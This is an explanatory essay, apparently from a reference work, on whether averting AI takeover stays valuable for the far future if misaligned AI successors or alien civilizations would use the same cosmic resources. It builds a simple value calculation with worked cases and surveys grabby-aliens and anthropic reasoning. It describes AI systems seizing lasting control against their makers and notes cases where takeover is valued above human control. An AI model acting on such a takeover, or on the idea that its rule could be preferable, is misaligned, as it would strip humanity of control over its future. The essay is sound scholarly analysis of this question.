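# Is averting AI takeover still valuable if AI successors or alien civilizations would fill the future?

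## What would fill the future if humans lost control to AI?

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems gain lasting control of the world against the wishes of the humans who made them. The most obvious reason to avert one is that it might kill or subjugate the people alive at the time. Many philosophers who write about the long-term future give more weight to humanity's descendants, who might live for billions of years and settle much of the universe, and who would lose that future in a takeover. But the AI would probably use the matter and energy that those descendants would have used, and alien civilizations might use some of it too. Whether averting takeover is good for the long-term future therefore depends on how a human future compares with what would replace it.

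### The argument from astronomical waste

*Astronomical Waste*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), gave the long-term case for preventing extinction its best-known form. The Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. Bostrom borrowed an earlier estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform about 10⁴² operations a second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so one star could run about 10²⁵ simulated people at a time, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. That many potential lives are lost for each century of delay in settling the supercluster, or about 10²⁹ for each second. Even if computers could not host people, and ten billion biological humans lived around each star instead, each second of delay would still lose more than ten trillion potential lives.

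Bostrom concluded that, for a standard utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four", ahead of settling space sooner. He reasoned that galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now could shift the date of settlement by years or decades at most. Such a delay loses a minute fraction of the total value, whereas never settling loses all of it. Cutting the risk of failure by one percentage point is worth one percent of the whole future, and one percent of a billion years is ten million years, so Bostrom claimed that such a cut would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

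Bostrom had in mind a total utilitarian, who holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, whether it belongs to humans, AIs or aliens. On this view, creating a new happy life is a gain, just as making an existing life happier is. Bostrom thought that many other views would lead to the same conclusion, as long as they add up what is good across people and do not give distant times less weight. He also needed future lives to be worth living on the whole, which he regarded as an undemanding assumption.

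### Why takeover is unlike an asteroid

In Bostrom's title, "astronomical waste" referred to the value lost through delay. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Astronomical waste*, most later writers use the phrase for the value lost if expansion into space fails or goes badly. One of the page's examples is Carl Shulman's remark about a sudden asteroid impact that makes humanity extinct. That case is simple to evaluate because nothing that could build a spacecraft survives, so the stars burn unused and the entire value of the human future is lost.

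That sum usually relies on an unstated assumption that a universe without humanity "is and stays empty". *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) states the assumption openly, works from it in the first part, and then drops it. The assumption could be wrong even if an asteroid wiped out humanity, because Earth has hundreds of millions of years left in which some other animal might give rise to a technological species.

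A takeover contradicts the premise far more directly, because it requires a successor. To hold the world against human opposition, AI systems would have to plan, keep power stations and factories running, and repair and replace themselves without help. Brian Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, made this point with the paperclip maximizer, the stock example of an AI with a pointless goal. He found it hard to see how such a system could cause human extinction without general intelligence. With general intelligence, he argued, it would expand beyond the Solar System and need scientists, engineers and a great many robots for its mines and factories. AI systems able to take Earth from humans could very likely build spacecraft as well.

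An AI able to fill the future would also need a motive to do so. The usual argument that it would have one is that almost any goal gives an agent a use for more resources. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković rely on this argument in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper about what advanced civilizations would do with their time. A civilization that aims at happiness can turn extra matter and energy into more happy minds, one that aims at knowledge can turn them into more computation and storage, and one that aims at paperclips can turn them into more paperclips.

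An AI might care about only one small place, such as the planet where it began. Bostrom has argued elsewhere that it would still have reason to gather resources from far away and use them at home. The physicist S. Jay Olson calculated how far away those resources could be in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022). Because the universe is expanding, nothing could ever return from the most distant places that probes from Earth could reach. Up to seven-eighths of the volume open to such an AI would therefore be worthless to it, and it would presumably not settle that part. The remaining eighth is still vastly larger than the Solar System. Expansion would go further if each settled galaxy had its own reasons to settle the next, and it would then not depend on the original goal surviving.

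Some writers doubt that any civilization would spread widely through space. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025), a paper on why humans have met no aliens, extends this doubt to robotic explorers. It argues that a long-lived civilization could easily send out a few self-replicating probes, but that visiting thousands of dim red stars, let alone billions, would probably yield little new science. It adds that a vast number of intelligent machines might endanger their builders. The first argument applies only to exploration and assumes civilizations not much more advanced than ours. An AI that could use a star's energy would have a reason to go there even if there were nothing to learn. The second argument applies better to AI, which might not send out copies of itself if it could not keep their goals fixed. An AI that took over might therefore stay home and remain silent, but this looks less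 likely than expansion.

An AI would also tend to keep whatever it took. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on the problems that rapid AI progress would bring, argues that the initial division of other star systems could last indefinitely. No spacecraft can outrun light, so a first mover could start to settle those systems before anyone could intercept it.

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or to permanently and drastically curtail its potential. An AI civilization spread across the supercluster would be intelligent and would have originated on Earth. If it also counts as life, then a takeover would be an existential catastrophe only by curtailing that potential, and we can't tell whether it would do so without first judging how valuable the AI's civilization would be.

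### The possibility of aliens

The premise of an empty universe faces another difficulty, which does not depend on AI. Other civilizations may exist, and some may be expanding civilizations, which spread between stars and galaxies and take control of the resources there. If one of them would eventually reach the region that Earth's descendants failed to settle, then even an asteroid that wiped out humanity would not leave that region permanently unused.

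Bostrom noted in a footnote that the Virgo Supercluster holds only a small part of the resources a civilization could colonize, but that the larger the region we consider, the less sure we can be that nobody else will have reached significant parts of it first. He considered only the supercluster, which was big enough for his purpose. His caveat matters more for arguments that assume humanity could claim the whole reachable universe.

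Nobody has yet seen an alien civilization. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) concludes from this that old, stable civilizations with self-running industry in space probably never arose in the part of the Galaxy from which they could have reached the Solar System. This conclusion covers only that region's past, so younger or more distant civilizations could still someday reach the same far-off galaxies as Earth's descendants.

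Aliens affect the stakes of AI takeover indirectly. If the AI expands, it holds the space instead of aliens, so the main comparison is between the AI and humanity. But aliens would limit how much space either could take, and if the AI stayed at home, they would take the space it left. Someone who thinks well of aliens may also regret an AI that blocks their expansion.

### How the question came up

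In an essay written in December 2011 and revised over several years, Tomasik, who was concerned above all with suffering, compared colonization by humans with colonization by a rogue AI and by extraterrestrials. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), objected to discussing the future as a choice between extinction and utopia, because outcomes in which humans die out can differ tremendously in how much suffering they contain. Brauner and Grosse-Holz devoted a section to the alternative colonizers in 2018. That year, Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend), asked which unaligned AIs would be good successors to humanity.

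The question then drew less attention than its importance might suggest. Matthew Barnett revived it in 2024 when he asked whether total utilitarians have any clear reason to favor alignment work. In 2025 Maxime Riché began a series of essays that brought in the estimates of how common expanding alien civilizations are. A more optimistic version of the idea also appears in wider debates about AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, recorded four speakers who held that AI could carry life from Earth, and with it a human legacy, into space.

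### Four ways the future could go

Take the region that a civilization from Earth could settle, and suppose that its fate is one of these:

1. A human-controlled civilization uses it. Humans, or descendants and successors of whom humans approved, decide what happens there.
2. A civilization run by misaligned AI uses it. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. Many such systems would be harmless or merely useless; the ones that matter for this comparison are those that would take over.
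3. An alien civilization uses it in our place.
4. Nobody uses it. The region stays empty of any civilization, as in the asteroid story.

Whoever uses the resources in place of a human-controlled civilization is a successor civilization, whether it comes from Earth or from somewhere else.

Digital minds, meaning minds that run on computers, could fill the future even if humans keep control. Bostrom's larger figure, the 10²⁹ lives a second, consists entirely of simulated people and exceeds his biological figure by a factor of about 10¹⁶, so practically everyone in the future he wanted to protect would be digital. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also count digital humans among the possible heirs of humanity, and in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, machines do most of the work of expansion for any civilization that succeeds at it. Whether humans kept control depends on who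 set the direction. A society that deliberately handed its affairs to AIs it had good reason to trust would not have suffered a takeover, because nothing would have happened against its wishes.

An AI takeover might not kill everyone. The AI could leave humans on Earth, in comfort or otherwise, and use everything else for its own ends. This would matter enormously to the survivors but hardly at all to a total utilitarian, because the survivors would have only one of the region's ten trillion stars. The long-term argument against takeover therefore depends almost entirely on what happens at the other stars.

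AI could also contribute to human extinction without taking over. Suppose terrorists used an AI system to design a pathogen that killed everyone, including the people who kept the data centers running. If the AI systems of that time could not maintain themselves, they would stop within weeks or months. Nothing from Earth would then expand into space, at least until some other animal developed technology, and this region of space would go to aliens or nobody.

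The future could also be a mix of outcomes. Humans and an AI might divide the nearby galaxies after a bargain or a stalemate, or aliens might take the far edge of the reachable universe and leave the middle empty for billions of years.

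## How is the value of averting takeover calculated when the space would not stay empty?

Bostrom could measure the loss from extinction by the value of the human future alone, because he compared that future with empty space. If someone else might use the same stars, the value of averting extinction is the difference in value between two futures, and so is the value of averting takeover. A little algebra shows why aliens affect these two differences in quite different ways.

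The algebra is simple bookkeeping and not a published result, but related work has been published. In *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019), Lukas Finnveden asked how much a civilization from Earth adds to the universe if aliens would otherwise have taken some of the space it settles. Riché's *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* (2025) compares an aligned civilization from Earth, a misaligned one, and aliens who settle the space if Earth produces neither.

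### The terms of the sum

Let R be the resources that a civilization from Earth would hold if it expanded. R is smaller than the reachable universe (the part of space that probes from Earth could ever reach), because aliens may reach much of it first.

The value produced from those resources depends on who holds them. Let h be the value that a human-controlled civilization produces from one unit of resources, a the value that a misaligned AI produces, and x the value that aliens produce. Zero means as good as leaving the resources unused, and a negative number means worse. Each value is an average over many civilizations that might arise. The average for a is over the AIs that would expand, and the average for x includes planets whose inhabitants lost control to an AI of their own.

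The last two quantities in the calculation are the recovered share, s, which is the fraction of R that other civilizations would eventually take if nothing from Earth expanded, and e, the chance that an AI in control of Earth would expand.

Suppose for the moment that humans would certainly expand if they kept control, and that an expanding AI would end up with exactly the same R as they would. Then:

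- If humans keep control, the region is worth R·h.
- If humans die out and leave no successor on Earth, aliens use the fraction s and the rest stays empty, so the region is worth R·s·x.
- If an AI takes over, it expands with chance e and produces R·a. With chance 1 − e it stays at home, and aliens take what they would have taken after an extinction. The region is worth R[e·a + (1 − e)·s·x].

An AI that stayed at home would still have the Solar System, but that is too small a part of R to show up in the result. Subtracting the other two futures from the human one gives

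Value of averting takeover = R[h − e·a − (1 − e)·s·x]

Value of averting extinction = R(h − s·x)

These are the values of going from a 100% chance of disaster to a 100% chance of human control. Moving one percentage point of probability from takeover to human control is worth one hundredth as much.

We can also compare the two disasters with each other. The future after a takeover, minus the future after an extinction, is

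R·e(a − s·x)

So takeover is the better of the two disasters if a is larger than s·x, and the worse if a is smaller. If the AI's civilization would have no value (a is zero) and aliens would have done some good with the space, a takeover by an AI that might expand is worse than a plague that kills everyone. Riché draws this conclusion about misaligned AI and is therefore interested in a neglected kind of safety work that would make such an AI less likely to expand.

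### Why aliens drop out when the AI expands

If e = 1, the AI expands just as humans would have, and the value of averting takeover shrinks to R(h − a), which does not depend on s or x.

Suppose aliens would reach a galaxy in five billion years if nobody from Earth got there first. They lose it whether humans or the AI settle it, so whatever they would have done there is missing from both futures and can't make one better than the other. Someone who is sure that the AI would expand can therefore decide whether to prefer human control without any opinion about aliens, however common or admirable they might be.

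Finnveden reached much the same result in a different way. In this report's notation, he put the expected value of the future at p·R(v − s·x), where p is the chance that intelligence from Earth survives long enough to settle space and v is the value per unit of the civilization it then builds, human or AI. Work against pandemics or nuclear war raises p, and each unit of p is worth R(v − s·x), which falls as aliens become more numerous or better. Work on AI alignment raises v, because an unaligned AI would probably colonize space too. Each unit of v is worth p·R, which does not include the alien term s·x.

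Grouping AI with other extinction risks can obscure the fact that an expanding AI would take space that aliens might otherwise fill. *Parfit + Singer + Aliens = ?*, an essay on what the discovery of alien life would mean for people who care about the long-term future, argues that valuable aliens would make extinction less special among catastrophes. Technologies that might either destroy humanity or bring about a utopia, such as AI and biotechnology, would then look like better gambles than before. This reasoning works for an engineered pathogen, and for an AI that perishes along with its victims. It fails for an AI that expands, because the aliens could not fill the space it occupied.

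A commenter suggested to Riché that letting a misaligned AI loose might be fairly similar to letting other civilizations take over. Riché disagreed, replying that humans and aliens are like random draws from the same pool of intelligent species, each of which has some chance of getting its AI to pursue good values. A misaligned AI does not come from that pool, because it is the result of a species failing to do this. So a and x need separate symbols, even if one guesses similar numbers for them.

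Aliens still matter a great deal to the value of averting extinction. Finnveden estimates s at 0.64, based on a simulation of how civilizations spread. If aliens are as good as humans, averting extinction is then worth 36 percent of what it would be worth if we gave no value to what aliens do. The figure rises to about 70 percent if aliens are half as good as humans, and to 164 percent if they do as much harm as humans do good. Riché, who uses a higher recovered share, agreed with a commenter that aliens reduce the value by at most a factor of ten. For a reduction that large, aliens as good as humans would have to recover nine-tenths of R.

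Aliens also reduce R. But R multiplies every line of the sum, so a smaller R cannot change whether an outcome is good or bad, or whether extinction is worse than takeover. The size of R matters only when we weigh the far future against something else, such as the welfare of people alive now. Finnveden expected Earth's share to be about a twentieth of the reachable universe, but thought even this reduction hardly mattered for priorities because estimates of the size of the future already differ by tens of orders of magnitude.

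That leaves the AI that takes over and stays at home, where aliens count in proportion to 1 − e. The value of e is a matter of judgment. Riché puts the chance that a misaligned AI goes on to found a space-faring civilization at 0.5. He argues that an AI needs less ability to destroy humanity than to destroy humanity and survive afterward, so the weaker ability may come first. Conflicts between AIs might also move too fast for them to think, making them less capable than they are at a human pace. And developers may train AIs not to care about their own survival or the distant future. The first reason concerns AIs that would never hold lasting control, so those cases count as extinction here, and some of the fast conflicts might end the same way. The chance should therefore be higher than 0.5 for an AI that has already secured the world. The cases below use 0.9 as an illustration, not an estimate.

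### Five worked cases

Let R = 1 and s = 0.64. The values of h, a and x are chosen only to show how the sum behaves.

| h | a | x | Averting takeover, e = 0.9 | Averting takeover, e = 1 | Averting extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.036 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.19 | −0.20 | −0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.06 | 1 | 1.64 |

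With a and x at zero we are back with the asteroid story, where every disaster costs the whole human future.

Someone who expects AIs to do a little good and aliens rather more (a = 0.1, x = 0.3) has slightly more reason to avert takeover than extinction, because an AI would occupy space that aliens would have used better. After an extinction, the region is worth 0.64 × 0.3, or about 0.19. If an AI settled all of it, it would be worth 0.1.

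If all three civilizations are equally good, averting takeover is worth almost nothing to the far future. Its value is 0.036, which is the one-in-ten chance that the AI stays at home multiplied by the 36 percent of R that no alien would ever reach. Averting extinction is worth ten times as much. A person with these values should worry about asteroids and pathogens, but has little reason to worry about how who is in charge affects the far future.

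Averting takeover does harm if h drops to 0.1 and the others are 0.3. A human future would still be better than an empty one, but the likely replacement would be three times as good. Averting takeover breaks even when h is about 0.29. Averting extinction breaks even at about 0.19, because aliens would leave part of the region empty. If h is between those two figures, saving humanity from an asteroid does good even though saving it from an AI takeover does harm.

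In the bottom row, aliens do as much harm as humans do good. This raises the value of averting extinction by more than half but leaves the value of averting takeover nearly unchanged, because an expanding AI would keep such aliens out just as humans would.

A lower e brings the value of averting takeover closer to the value of averting extinction. With Riché's e of 0.5, the value is 0.85 in the second row, 0.18 in the third and −0.15 in the fourth.

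Human expansion can be better than no expansion even if it does more harm than good in itself, provided that it displaces something worse. According to Finnveden, the aliens would have to be more than 1.4 times as bad as a civilization from Earth, which corresponds to a recovered share of about 70 percent. At 64 percent, they would have to be about 1.6 times as bad. This argument gives no reason to prefer humans to an AI that expands, because the AI would displace the same aliens.

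### What the sum leaves out

Humans might keep control and never leave the Solar System, whether from lack of interest, from a deliberate decision or because some later disaster stopped them. If g is the chance that they do expand, the value of averting takeover becomes

R[g(h − s·x) − e(a − s·x)]

When g and e are equal, this reduces to R·e(h − a), and the alien term cancels again. The cancellation requires only that humans and the AI are equally likely to expand, not that either is certain to. If humans are less likely to expand than the AI, the alien term does not cancel. With the values from the second row and g = 0.5, averting takeover is worth about 0.49 instead of 0.89. If humans would never expand, the only far-future reason to stop the AI is to keep the space free for aliens, and that is a good reason only if a is smaller than s·x.

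The cancellation also depends on the AI getting the same R as humans. A head start of a few thousand years would make little difference over billions of years of travel, but a lasting difference in speed would matter more. In Finnveden's main calculation, all probes move at 80 percent of the speed of light. If an AI's probes were faster than ours, it would take galaxies that aliens would have held in a human future. The value of those galaxies to the aliens would then count against takeover, or in its favor if the aliens were bad.

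The timing of aliens' arrival also matters, because some resources run out. Aliens may reach a region billions of years after Earth's descendants would have, and stars like the Sun burn for only about ten billion years. Red dwarfs last far longer, so the loss depends on which resources a civilization can use. The simplest correction is to count only the part of the recovered share that is still usable when the aliens arrive. If aliens do good, this correction makes extinction somewhat worse than the formula implies, but it doesn't change the calculation for an AI that expands at once.

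If another intelligent species arose on Earth after human extinction, it might claim part of R. Starting later would put some territory out of its reach, because the universe is expanding. According to Finnveden's figures, a civilization that appeared ten billion years from now could reach only 15 percent of the volume that we could, though one that appeared within a few hundred million years would lose far less. If the new species did good, extinction would be less of a loss than the formula gives. An AI takeover would rule this out, since even an AI that never left Earth would presumably keep control of it.

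Ignoring what happens when civilizations meet weakens the main result more than any other omission. The calculation assumes that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it forever and has no effect on the neighbors. Finnveden notes that neighbors might fight instead, and that aliens would eventually reach 64 percent of the space that Earth's descendants had settled first. He cites Phil Torres, who seems to expect most civilizations to attack before their neighbors can, and Anders Sandberg, who suggests that nobody would have a motive to attack a defender able to destroy everything worth taking. Neighbors might also trade. If aliens were experimenting on minds without regard for their suffering, a civilization that cared could pay them to use an equivalent of an anesthetic. A human civilization might offer this trade where a misaligned AI would not, or the AI might be better at avoiding wars.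 Either way, the aliens' own territory would be worth different amounts in the two futures, and x would matter again even with e = 1.

Finally, the sum assumes that twice the resources produce twice the value. Finnveden makes the same assumption but points out that it fails for anyone who values going from zero to a thousand galaxies more than going from one thousand to three thousand. For such a person, R is no longer a common factor, so it can change the ranking. A small region under human control might give them most of what they want, in which case it would matter much more whether an AI left humans a few galaxies or none.

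## How much of our share of space would aliens take?

Nobody has detected an alien civilization, so researchers can't measure the recovered share s directly. They instead estimate how often planets give rise to expanding civilizations, then calculate how far those civilizations would spread. One piece of evidence is that the sky looks lifeless, which is called the Fermi observation after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950, "Where are they?" The other is that we exist, and people disagree sharply about what that shows.

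Riché's Civ-Saturation Hypothesis says that s is high, meaning that someone will take most of the resources whether or not humanity expands. A high s would matter a good deal for the value of averting extinction, but it would matter for the value of averting AI takeover mainly if the AI might not expand into space.

### Uncertainty in the Drake equation

The traditional way to estimate the number of civilizations is the Drake equation. It multiplies the rate at which stars form in the Milky Way by the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins, the fraction of planets with life that produce intelligence, the fraction of intelligent species that become detectable, and the number of years they stay detectable. The product is the number of civilizations in the galaxy that we could detect today.

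Most people who use the Drake equation put in a single best guess for each factor. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) showed that this can badly mislead, because it hides the possibility that civilizations are extremely rare. Suppose nine factors determine the chance that a civilization arises around a given star, and all we know about each factor is that it lies between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, and the nine guesses multiply to one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars we should then expect 100 civilizations, and the chance of finding none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if we draw each factor at random from its range, and repeat this many times, the galaxy turns out empty 21 percent of the time, because a few low draws are enough to make the product tiny.

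Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with real estimates. Published values for the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy run from 0.0003 to 100 million. When they drew each factor at random from the values in the literature, the median result was 100 civilizations, but 30 percent of results were below one, and 10 percent were so low that we would be alone in the observable universe. They thought even this understated our ignorance, because nobody knows how life began. If it needed large molecules to assemble by chance, the rate at which life starts falls exponentially with the size of those molecules. They therefore treated the fraction of habitable planets with life as uncertain by 200 orders of magnitude. Sandberg's popular summary of the paper, also called *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, adds that seeing no sign of aliens should change our estimates of the least certain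 factors the most, which strengthens the case that life is rare.

If we are alone in the reachable universe, s is zero. But s could still be high if we are alone only in our galaxy, because one expanding civilization for every million galaxies would be enough to fill nearly all of that universe. The Drake equation counts civilizations in one galaxy at one moment, whereas s depends on every civilization that will ever expand into the space Earth's descendants would have used, over tens of billions of years.

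### Estimating the number of expanding civilizations

Expanding civilizations should be easier to study than quiet ones because they would be hard to miss. Olson studied them on this basis in a series of papers. According to *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin et al., 2021), he inferred their expansion speed from the absence of large alien territories in our sky, and set their overall birth rate by assuming that humanity appeared at a typical time for an expanding civilization. He also needed a function for how the birth rate varies over cosmic time.

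Olson's formula gives the fraction of space still unclaimed at a given date as e⁻ᵏ, where k is the average number of civilizations that would have reached a given point by then if none of them blocked another. This is the chance that nobody has reached the point, assuming civilizations arise independently. About 90 percent of space is still unclaimed when k is 0.1, and about 5 percent when k is 3. Tristan Cook used the formula in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) and found that most combinations of assumptions left the universe either almost empty or completely full. Few fall in between because estimates of the density of civilizations span so many orders of magnitude. An intermediate value of s therefore mostly reflects how much weight we give to crowded universes versus empty ones.

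Hanson and colleagues call expanding civilizations "grabby" and describe them with a birth rate, a speed, and a power n that governs how births increase with time. The power comes from Brandon Carter's 1983 model, in which life must pass through n hard steps, each of which would usually take far longer than the planet lasts. The chance of completing all n steps within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing a civilization.

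We can roughly estimate the number of hard steps from Earth's history. On the few planets that complete every step, each one takes the same time on average, regardless of difficulty, and so does the habitable period left after the last step. For a planet habitable for 5.4 billion years with n hard steps, this average is 5.4 billion years divided by n + 1. Life appeared on Earth after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests twelve steps. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests four. Hanson and colleagues used six as their middle estimate and considered three to twelve plausible.

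These numbers make humanity look early. Small, dim stars can burn for trillions of years, and if their planets are habitable, the power law implies that most civilizations will arise there in the distant future. Hanson and colleagues calculated that more than 99 percent of advanced life would appear after today, unless there were fewer than three hard steps and no planet stayed habitable longer than 50 billion years. They explain our early arrival by proposing that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe and prevent others from arising inside their territory, so a civilization that sees no aliens must have arisen before then.

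The empty sky also suggests that any expanding civilizations move fast. Slow ones would be visible for a long time before they arrived, so we would probably see some. If they travel at more than about three-quarters of the speed of light, they arrive soon after the light that would reveal them, and few observers see them coming. On this model, grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe, and each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Earth's descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Each territory grows until it meets another, so hardly any of humanity's share would stay empty, and s would be close to one.

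### What our existence tells us

However rare life is, a large enough universe will contain observers, and all of them will find that life began on their planet. Life on Earth therefore doesn't by itself show that life begins easily. Philosophers have proposed different rules for reasoning about this. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we reason as if we were a random pick from the observers who actually exist in some chosen group, called the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), we reason as if we were a random pick from all possible observers. In practice, applying SIA means multiplying the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers like us that would exist if it were true, which favors universes full of civilizations.

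The Fermi observation pulls the other way, and the two together produce a surprisingly definite estimate. Let D be the average number of expanding civilizations that would have reached our galaxy by now. The chance that none has done so is e⁻ᴰ. If a fixed fraction of civilizations expands, the number of civilizations like ours is proportional to D. SIA therefore gives each hypothesis a weight of D × e⁻ᴰ. In this illustration, four values of D start out equally likely:

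| D | Probability after seeing an empty galaxy | Probability after also applying SIA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 42% | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 42% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 16% | 97% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% |

An empty galaxy rules out the densest universe but hardly distinguishes between the two sparsest. SIA then shifts nearly all the probability to the densest universe in which an empty galaxy is still unsurprising. The starting probabilities matter little, as long as they give some chance to life being common. That universe will become crowded, because many more civilizations will have time to arise and spread over the next tens of billions of years than have had so far.

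The standard objection to SIA is the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories, one of which implies a universe with a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother, since SIA already makes the larger universe almost certain. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* applies this reasoning to a real scientific question, whether life can travel between stars. Universes where it can would have a billion times as many civilizations, so we probably live in one. Life should then be widespread in our galaxy even if it hardly ever begins from scratch. Anyone who thinks this is too easy a way to settle a question in biology has the same reason to distrust a high s that rests on SIA.

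### Finnveden's simulation

Finnveden got his estimate of 64 percent by combining SIA with the observation that our galaxy is empty, then simulating the result. He took his starting distribution from Sandberg and colleagues, including an uncertainty of fifty orders of magnitude about how often life begins, but chose to center it on life being very rare. He assumed that a civilization typically takes about 4.5 billion years to develop after its planet forms, as ours did. He then simulated a region of roughly 400 billion galaxies, represented by about 100,000 points, from the Big Bang to 60 billion years later. At each step, every unclaimed point had a small chance of producing a civilization, which then spread outward in all directions.

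At the median density, probes from Earth would arrive first in only 0.5 percent of the space they could reach, and aliens would eventually have taken nearly all of that space if we hadn't. Averaged over all densities, Earth's share rises to 5 percent of the reachable universe, and s, the fraction of that share that aliens would otherwise take, falls to 64 percent. The averages differ so much from the median figures because in a sparse universe, which SIA makes improbable, Earth would get an enormous territory that nobody else would ever reach.

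Finnveden varied his assumptions and found that s stayed between about 50 and 80 percent. The timing of planet formation and of civilizations' development mattered most. If habitable planets formed early and civilizations develop quickly, aliens have had a long time to arrive, so their absence is strong evidence that they are rare, and s falls to 49 percent. If both happen late, s rises to 81 percent. The speed of the probes makes no difference if they can stop to refuel, because two effects cancel exactly. Faster probes would reach more of our share, but they would also have had more opportunity to reach our galaxy already, so their absence implies that fewer civilizations send them.

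### Cook's model and the dispute over earliness

Cook built a more detailed model with eight uncertain parameters, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps, the longest time a planet can stay habitable, the fraction of civilizations that expand and how fast they expand. Cook then applied several rules for reasoning about our existence. With middling starting assumptions, the probability that we are alone in the observable universe is below 0.1 percent under SIA, but 85 percent under SSA with civilizations that have not expanded as the reference class.

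The 85 percent contradicts Hanson and colleagues, who implicitly used this version of SSA and concluded that grabby aliens are on their way. Cook argues that they switched reference classes partway through. They counted the hard steps by comparing Earth with other planets that stay habitable for about five billion years, but argued that humanity is early by comparing it with civilizations on all planets, including those that last for trillions of years. Among civilizations on planets like Earth, humanity is not particularly early, since star formation is dying out and nearly all of them will have appeared within about 50 billion years. If the comparison includes all planets, our short-lived planet is evidence against the combination of many hard steps and many long-lived habitable planets, because that combination would make us very unusual. Without that combination, humanity is not strangely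 early, so no deadline is needed to explain when we appeared.

If the criticism is right, earliness is a weak reason to believe in a high s, and the case depends on SIA or on the decision theory discussed below. The earliness argument could still hold if planets around red dwarfs, the smallest and longest-lived stars, can host advanced life. According to Cook, someone certain that they can should expect expanding neighbors even under SSA. But someone who started out only 99.7 percent sure that some planets stay habitable for more than ten billion years would still end up with a 58 percent probability of being alone.

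In an online discussion of *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, a commenter gave a reason to doubt that red dwarfs dominate. Their planets may last longer, but they may also have less room and energy for life, and the power law magnifies these disadvantages as well as the advantage in time. The commenter expected this argument to make little difference under SIA, because SIA already counts against red dwarfs being habitable. More civilizations around red dwarfs would not increase the number on planets like ours, and some of them might have expanded and prevented us from arising.

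### Why copies change the answer

SIA is a rule about what to believe, but Finnveden and Cook both prefer to change how we make decisions and leave our beliefs as they are. Their approach, anthropic decision theory, starts from the fact that the universe appears to be infinite or extremely large. Cook cites an estimate by the physicist Max Tegmark that an exact copy of you exists about 10 to the power of 10²⁹ meters away. That copy faces the same choice with the same evidence, and will decide the same way.

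Causal decision theory counts only what an act causes, so distant copies of you do not matter. Evidential decision theory also counts what an act indicates, and your choosing to prevent a pandemic indicates that all your copies choose the same. If civilizations like ours are common, you have more copies, so the choice matters more under evidential decision theory.

Suppose we have seen an empty sky and think two kinds of universe are equally likely. In the empty kind, Earth's descendants would get 100 units of resources, and aliens would recover none of them if our descendants were absent. In the crowded kind, our descendants would get 5 units, and aliens would recover all 5. A causal decision theorist expects 52.5 units, of which aliens would recover 2.5, so s is about 5 percent. Now suppose there are a thousand copies of us in the crowded universe for each one in the empty universe. Someone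 who takes responsibility for all the copies counts 5,000 units in the crowded universe and 100 in the empty one, so s rises to 98 percent without any change in the astronomy.

Riché's 2025 synthesis shows the same pattern with actual estimates. He treats Finnveden's model as the conservative source and Cook's as his best guess. If our choices govern those of our exact copies, s is 64 percent on Finnveden's figures and 84 percent on Cook's. If copies don't count, Riché finds the Civ-Saturation Hypothesis mostly incorrect, with s at most 1 percent on Finnveden's starting distribution and at most 50 percent on Cook's. These limits differ so much because the starting assumptions matter again without copies, and Finnveden had assumed that life was extremely rare to show that anthropic reasoning would overcome that assumption.

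Riché's contrast between the two decision theories leaves out an important case, a causal decision theorist who accepts SIA as a rule of belief. She would be almost certain that expanding aliens exist, and Finnveden's 64 percent would be her ordinary expectation for Earth's share. So a high s requires either SIA or some responsibility for one's copies, but it does not strictly require evidential decision theory. Someone who adopted both SIA and responsibility for their copies would count the copies twice, and should probably pick one.

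The most cautious version of the argument counts only our exact copies. Riché thinks our choices are also evidence about the choices of people similar to us, or even of anyone in a position to shape a civilization's expansion. He expects this to push s above 84 percent. Exact copies by definition see an empty sky, so they become scarce in very crowded universes, but similar agents who arose at other times do not become scarce in this way. A commenter on *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* made a related point by comparing two hypotheses. Under the first, Earth is certain to have life and no other planet does, while under the second, every planet has a 50 percent chance of life. SIA favors the first by two to one, because it makes our existence twice as likely. Anthropic decision theory gives far more weight to the second, where countless other agents reason much as we do.

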